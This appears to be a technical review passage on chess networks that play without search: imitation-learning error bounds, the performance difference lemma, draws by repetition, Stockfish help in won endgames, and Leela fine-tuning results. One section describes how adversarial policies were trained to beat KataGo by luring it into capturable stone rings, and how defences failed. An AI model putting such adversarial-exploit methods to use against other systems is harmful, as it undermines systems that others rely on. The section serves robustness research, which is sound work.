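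In Horde, the network won 31 of its 250 engine games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table gives 76 as the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues find it notable that the network did better as Black, the side with the unfamiliar goal. But Black had the easier task, winning about 61 percent of the games between the Fairy-Stockfish levels. Black's goal also rewards capturing whatever can be safely taken, a habit that works in normal chess.

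The network's legal-move rate in Horde is 95.96 percent. At that rate, a player would have an 81 percent chance of making at least one illegal move in a 40-move game.

### Following the rules and playing well

Mészáros and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of *compositional generalisation*, the ability to combine things learned separately in new ways. No player had three queens in the training games, yet the network nearly always made legal moves in such positions. Early in training, it learned to move only its own side's pieces before it learned how each of them moves. The researchers conclude that the network captures more of the structure of chess than statistical pattern matching would explain.

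A third queen moves exactly like the first, so it seems that a network could pass most of these tests by learning a separate pattern for each kind of piece, without understanding the game as a whole. Such patterns are still flexible knowledge, and more than a store of remembered positions. The disagreement about legal moves is largely about what to call this ability.

The claim about planning depends more on whether the network can work out what to do in a new situation. The puzzle results support Mészáros and colleagues, because the network still found the only good move when the set of pieces was new. But its games against engines support the sceptic, because it played much worse from shuffled starting positions and, when the goal of the game was changed, worse than even the weakest engine. It had learned to reproduce many of Stockfish's decisions, but not the general procedure that lets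 a search program reach new ones.

Some difficulty remains even with search. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela with two seconds of search per move, and its average loss rose from 4 centipawns in well-known positions to 54 on random boards. Part of that increase probably comes from the random boards being harder, and part from Leela's evaluator never having trained on anything like them.

### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

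Random boards are unlikely to reveal a weakness that appears only in a particular kind of position. In Go, researchers have found such weaknesses by training a program to look for them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their *adversary* repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only how to beat it. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and its training took about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

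The adversary won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72 percent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is usually above 99 percent for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games without computer help.

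KataGo learned from self-play rather than by imitating experts, and it uses search. These results therefore show that search gives only partial protection, but they do not show that imitation is especially fragile. They also show that a program can have a superhuman record against ordinary opponents and still make an error that a beginner could learn to avoid. The chess networks earned their ratings against opponents that had not trained to beat them, so those ratings would not reveal a similar weakness. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that people might find one through repeated play, because their network nearly always makes the same move in the same position.

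KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested a later KataGo, which had practised much longer on such positions, and two other defences. They trained a new adversary against each, and these were its results when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move:

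| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Longer training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

All three adversaries used some version of the ring. The first two defences worked well against the attacks the defender had trained on, and they made new attacks harder to find. But the defender did not generalize from those attacks. Adversaries beat it again by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a person.

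The transformer's failure rules out the convolutional design as the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy would play toward. A network trained on recorded games is similarly limited because it learns mainly about positions the players tended to reach.

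## Why accurate predictions can still lose or draw games

A searchless network can lose in ordinary positions to opponents not trained to beat it. It may agree with its teacher on most moves and still lose or draw games it should have won, because accuracy counts every position equally, while a single move can decide a game. Simple mathematics shows how much a given accuracy guarantees and which measurement better predicts results.

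### What agreement guarantees

Suppose a network imitates an expert that always plays the same move in the same position. Let ε be the share of positions in the expert's own games where the network would choose a different move, and let T be the number of moves the expert makes in a game. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

Now let the expert and the network each play a game against the same opponent, who answers the same moves in the same way. The two games are identical until the network first departs from the expert's choice. An average game by the expert contains εT positions where the network would depart, so the chance of any departure is at most εT. Without a departure the scores are equal, and with one the network scores at most a full point less. Therefore

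expert's expected score − network's expected score ≤ εT

With T = 40, a network that disagrees in one position out of 400 is sure to score within 0.1 of the expert. The guarantee disappears once it disagrees in one position out of 40, because εT is then 1 and a score can't fall by more than that. Real networks are far past this point. One of the small action-value networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained chose Stockfish's preferred move in 63 percent of test positions, which makes εT 14.8. (Those positions came from games between people, so 37 percent is only a rough substitute for ε.)

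Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a better-known and larger bound, T²ε, for tasks in which penalties add up step by step. In driving, for example, every second off the road might lose up to one point, so an early departure can lose up to T points instead of one. Multiplying T by the εT chance of a departure gives T²ε, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. In chess it only doubles, because a game has one result however long it lasts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a general bound for both cases, proportional to the range of the total reward times εT.

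Foster and colleagues also proved that long tasks need not be harder to imitate. Suppose a network minimises its log loss on complete games by a consistent expert, some setting of its parameters reproduces that expert exactly, and the total reward has a fixed range. Then the number of training games it needs to come close to the expert's score does not depend on how long the games are. But a 16-layer network probably has no setting that reproduces Stockfish's search exactly, and in that case more training games can't remove all the errors.

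### The value lost on each move

The εT bound is so weak because it treats every disagreement as a lost game. A more useful calculation weighs each move by what it costs. Let V(s) be the expert's expected score from position s, and Q(s, a) its expected score if someone else first plays move a there and the expert then takes over. The loss of the move is

L(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a)

The *performance difference lemma*, from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, relates these losses to the final score. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives the form for tasks of fixed length, which suits a chess game:

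expert's expected score − network's expected score = average of [L(s₁, a₁) + … + L(s_T, a_T)]

Here s₁ to s_T are the positions that the network reaches in its own games, and a₁ to a_T are the moves it makes in them. The equation is exact. To prove it, let G_k be the expected score when the network plays the first k moves and the expert plays the rest. Then G₀ is the expert's expected score and G_T is the network's. G_(k−1) and G_k differ only in who makes move k, so the difference between them is the average loss on that move. Adding these differences over all T moves gives the lemma.

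In the rook ending, the expert plays h3, which has a 41 percent chance of winning. The king move has a 40 percent chance, and capturing the pawn has none. A network that always plays the king move never agrees with the expert but loses only one percentage point. A network that plays h3 nine times out of ten and otherwise captures the pawn agrees with the expert 90 percent of the time but loses 4.1 points on average.

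The lemma also shows that a small average loss per move can produce a large rating gap. Stockfish, under the limits used to label the data, would average 50 percent against a copy of itself. The 270M network's rating implies a score of about 8.5 percent against the same opponent. Spread over 40 moves, the difference of 41.5 percentage points is only about one point per move. A network could lose that much by playing slightly inferior moves throughout, or by playing perfectly except for one serious blunder in most games.

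L is negative when the network plays a better move than the expert would have. The network surpasses the expert when these gains exceed its losses on other moves.

### How rare blunders add up

Move-matching accuracy barely registers blunders that occur once in a hundred moves. Yet over 40 moves, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 percent, if each move carries the same independent risk. The risk for other rates and lengths is as follows:

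| Chance of a blunder per move | 20 moves | 40 moves | 80 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 55% | 80% |
| 1% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |

If two players would otherwise draw every game, but one blunders on just 1 percent of moves and loses each time, that player scores 33 percent instead of 50, a deficit of about 120 Elo points. This fits the masters' finding that most of the DeepMind network's losses to bots resulted from a single tactical mistake.

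### Choosing by estimated values

The DeepMind player chooses the move with the highest estimated value, so the accuracy of its estimates also limits how much it can lose on each move. Suppose every estimate is within δ of the true value, and the network plays move a although move b is better. It must have rated a at least as high as b. Since a's true value is at most δ below its estimate and b's is at most δ above its estimate, a is worse than b by at most 2δ. If δ is 3 percentage points, the network might rate a move worth 41 percent at 38 and a move worth 35.5 percent at 38.5. It would then play the second move and lose 5.5 points.

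By the lemma, the total loss over a game is at most 2δT. Errors of half a percentage point could therefore add up to a loss of 40 points over 40 moves, almost the whole gap between the 270M network and its oracle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the equivalent theorem for tasks with no fixed end, which Singh and Yee proved in 1994, and calls its bound pessimistic but finite. In such tasks, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1, and the bound is 2γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a 1 percent error in the values allows a loss of up to 198 percent.

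Actual losses should be much smaller than these bounds allow. The worst case requires the network to overrate the move it plays and underrate the best one, by the full amount, on every turn. An error that raises the values of all moves equally doesn't change which move the network plays. However, picking the highest of 30 estimates tends to select moves that the network overrates, which may contribute to the optimistic style the masters noticed.

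### Drift into unfamiliar positions

The lemma adds up losses in positions that the network reaches, while a test set usually contains positions that other players reached. These two sets of positions can differ greatly because, as Clark and Storkey noted for Go, mistakes lead to positions that the training data don't cover. The network is more likely to make another mistake there.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example in which errors compound this way. To illustrate their formula, suppose a program writes a row of 40 identical digits by copying the previous digit each time, and miscopies 1 percent of the time. It gets 0.4 digits wrong on average if it always copies from a correct row. If it copies from its own output, one mistake makes every later digit wrong until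 another mistake happens to correct it, and the average rises to 6.4.

One remedy, DAgger, has the imitator act and the expert record what it would have done in the resulting positions. DAgger adds these choices to the data, retrains the imitator on everything collected so far, and repeats. Anthony and colleagues did much the same in Hex, using tree search to label positions from the network's own play.

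With this kind of training, Ross and colleagues can measure ε, the rate at which the imitator disagrees with the expert, on positions the imitator itself reaches. If each disagreement loses at most u, the total loss over T moves is at most about uεT. For example, an imitator that agrees with the expert 63 percent of the time would lose at most about 15 points over 40 moves if each disagreement lost at most one point. The value of u is small when the expert could quickly recover from the imitator's mistakes. In chess it can be close to a full point, because no expert can recover from a move that allows checkmate.

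The DeepMind network received no such training, but its training positions came from games between people of all strengths, and many of them arose after blunders. The network has therefore probably seen more positions like the ones it blunders into than it would have if trained on Stockfish's own games.

### Repetition

A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so a player who is winning must avoid returning to earlier positions. The DeepMind network can't detect repetitions because its input leaves out the earlier positions. A move worth 90 percent on its first appearance may be worth only 50 percent, the value of a draw, when it completes a repetition, but the network receives the same input in both cases.

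To handle draws by repetition, Ruoss and colleagues had the program check whether each move would complete a repetition and, if so, replace the network's estimate with 50 percent. The program therefore avoids the repetition when it is winning and chooses it when it is losing. The check looks only one move ahead, so the program still can't deliberately avoid positions in which its opponent can force a repetition.

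The check uses the exact rules and the game record to work out what a move leads to. This is very little lookahead, no more than a state-value player does for every legal move. The model can't detect repetitions because its input omits earlier positions. A searchless player could be given them, as Leela's networks are, along with markers for repeated positions.

### Won positions without a plan

The network's other failure comes from its training labels, which were the same for every forced checkmate. It learned to rate a mate in three and a mate in twenty as equally good, along with many moves that keep an overwhelming advantage.

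In a game between the 9M network and a person with a blitz rating of 2145, the network could have moved a knight to h6 with check and forced mate in three. It moved the knight to d6 instead, which forced mate in five. This move alone did no harm, since the position was still winning. But the network keeps no record of the line it was following, so it may start on a different route to mate with each move.

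The performance difference lemma shows why a network with accurate values can still draw a won game. If Stockfish took over after any of the moves that delay mate, it would still win, so each of those moves has a loss of zero and the network's estimate of a 100 percent chance of winning is correct. Only the move that finally allows a draw loses the half-point. Training on labels that fell slightly with each extra move to mate would favor the shorter route.

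Unnecessary moves also give the model more chances to blunder. If each move carries a 0.5 percent risk, 40 extra moves add an 18 percent chance of at least one blunder.

The program finishes its games with help from Stockfish, the engine also used to produce its training data. When the network rates all of its five best moves above 99 percent, the program uses Stockfish to check that they are winning. If they are, it plays the one Stockfish ranks highest.

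Using Stockfish to finish won games weakens the claim of play without search, though only for part of the game. The program consults Stockfish after the network has reached a position with five apparently winning moves, so Stockfish's help doesn't explain how the network got there. But the Lichess ratings include that help, and Ruoss and colleagues do not report how often Stockfish intervened or what the rating would have been without it. The effect was probably larger against bots than against people, who often resign by that stage.

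### Learning from results instead of from a search

Better inputs and labels would address repetition and indecision, but not the more general mismatch between training and play. In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues argued that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. Visit counts suit a player that can keep searching, and the training games also come from such players. A network playing without search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions, which is the drift described above.

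They therefore trained Leela's BT4 network further on its own searchless games. BT4 appears to be the network that Monroe and colleagues call Leela-CF, with a rating of 2374. It played 1,024 games at once for 2,000 training steps, making one move per game in each step. If v is its expected score before a move and v′ is the opponent's expected score afterwards, the move's advantage is

A = (1 − v′) − v

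If the network's expected score was 0.55 before a move and its opponent's is 0.40 after it, the move's advantage is (1 − 0.40) − 0.55 = 0.05. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative one less likely. When a game ends, the actual result replaces the estimate.

This kind of training can make a network settle on a few moves before it has tried the alternatives. With nothing to prevent it, the network put 99.9 percent of its probability on a single sequence for the first four moves of the game, counting both sides' moves. Miłosz and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty equal to the sum of

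p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

over all legal moves, where p_old is the original network's probability and p_new the current one. If a move falls from 30 percent to 3 percent, its term is 0.3 × ln 10, or about 0.69. The term grows without limit as the new probability approaches zero. A move that started at 0.1 percent costs almost nothing to drop. The penalty thus protects moves that the original network considered promising.

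They also varied the temperature so that the network wouldn't play aimlessly in won games during training. They set it to the entropy of the predicted result, which is about 1.1 when a win, draw and loss are equally likely and near zero when the result is certain. In one endgame, only one of 24 legal moves gave checkmate. The original network gave that move a probability of 68.7 percent and gave 26.6 percent to a check that wasn't mate. The predicted result was almost certain, so the temperature fell to 0.008 and the program always chose the mate.

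Fine-tuning with the penalty and the varying temperature raised the network's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and on mates in four from 77.2 to 81.4 percent. Its rating rose by about 12 points, with a margin of error of 8. When fine-tuned with the same method at a fixed temperature, the network gained 17 points and scored 52 percent in 1,000 games against the original.

These gains in strength are small and may not be real. The 17-point result was the highest of many variants, each trained only once, so luck probably inflates it. For comparison, a search of 400 simulations added 566 points to an older Leela policy. If the mismatch explains much of that gap, this short training run removed very little of the mismatch.

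### Puzzle skill and playing strength

The same experiments show that a network can get better at puzzles without getting better at chess. This table compares several ways of training BT4 further. The three self-play versions used the varying temperature, and the *entropy bonus* rewards a network for spreading its probability over all legal moves:

| Further training | Puzzles solved | Puzzles rated 2400 or higher | Change in Elo |
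|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 60.0% | – |
| Self-play, no penalty or bonus | 94.1% | 60.5% | +10 |
| Self-play with entropy bonus | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Self-play with penalty for dropping promising moves | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

The network trained only on puzzle solutions improved the most at puzzles, including ones it had never seen, but scored only 22 percent in 1,000 games against the original. A player trained with a much stronger entropy bonus solved 83 percent of a set of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original.

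Miłosz and colleagues attribute the puzzle-trained network's collapse to training on a fixed set of positions rather than positions from its own games. Puzzles are also unusual because each one contains a winning move. A network trained only on them may learn to predict winning sacrifices in positions where none exist.

By the lemma, the fall from 50 to 22 percent over 40 moves amounts to an average loss of only 0.7 percentage points per move. Most moves in a game aren't puzzles, so slightly worse play in ordinary positions can lose far more than solving a few extra tactical puzzles gains.

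Ruoss and colleagues found that puzzle accuracy correlated strongly with playing strength among their own networks. That is plausible for networks trained in the same way on the same kind of positions, but the correlation does not hold between different kinds of network. Leela's policy solved 88.6 percent of their puzzles and the 9M network solved 88.9 percent, yet Leela's policy was rated 267 points higher. The 270M network solved 95.4 percent and was no stronger than Leela's policy. The experiments on network depth and Stockfish's search time are therefore weaker evidence about playing strength, because they report only puzzle and move accuracy.

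### Moves the network had nearly ruled out

Self-play corrected some of BT4's mistakes much more readily than others. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the positions that made up the 100,000 puzzles. Miłosz and colleagues grouped these by the probability it had given to the right move, and checked how many the two versions with a penalty tying them to the original network later got right:

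| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0 |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

The right move had been the network's second choice in 71 percent of the 6,840 positions. Fine-tuning mostly reversed close decisions, since the wrong move had typically led by 6.5 percentage points where fine-tuning succeeded and by 24 points where it failed.

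In some of these positions, the network already contained the information needed to choose the right move. In one puzzle, the original policy ranked a winning queen sacrifice third, although the network's value output gave the position after the sacrifice a 100 percent score. This fits the earlier finding that Leela's networks can find a solution and then override it. Once such a move is played in self-play, the value output immediately gives it a high score.

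Self-play can only reward moves that the network tries, which explains why it did not recover solutions with very low probabilities. The training was also short, and the penalty kept both versions close to the original network, so longer training or a weaker penalty might recover some of them. A tree search depends less on the network's initial probabilities. In the formula given earlier for choosing which move to visit, an untried move with a policy probability of 1 percent has a bonus of 0.3 after 400 visits to the position. The search will eventually try that move and evaluate the result, unless other moves look clearly better.
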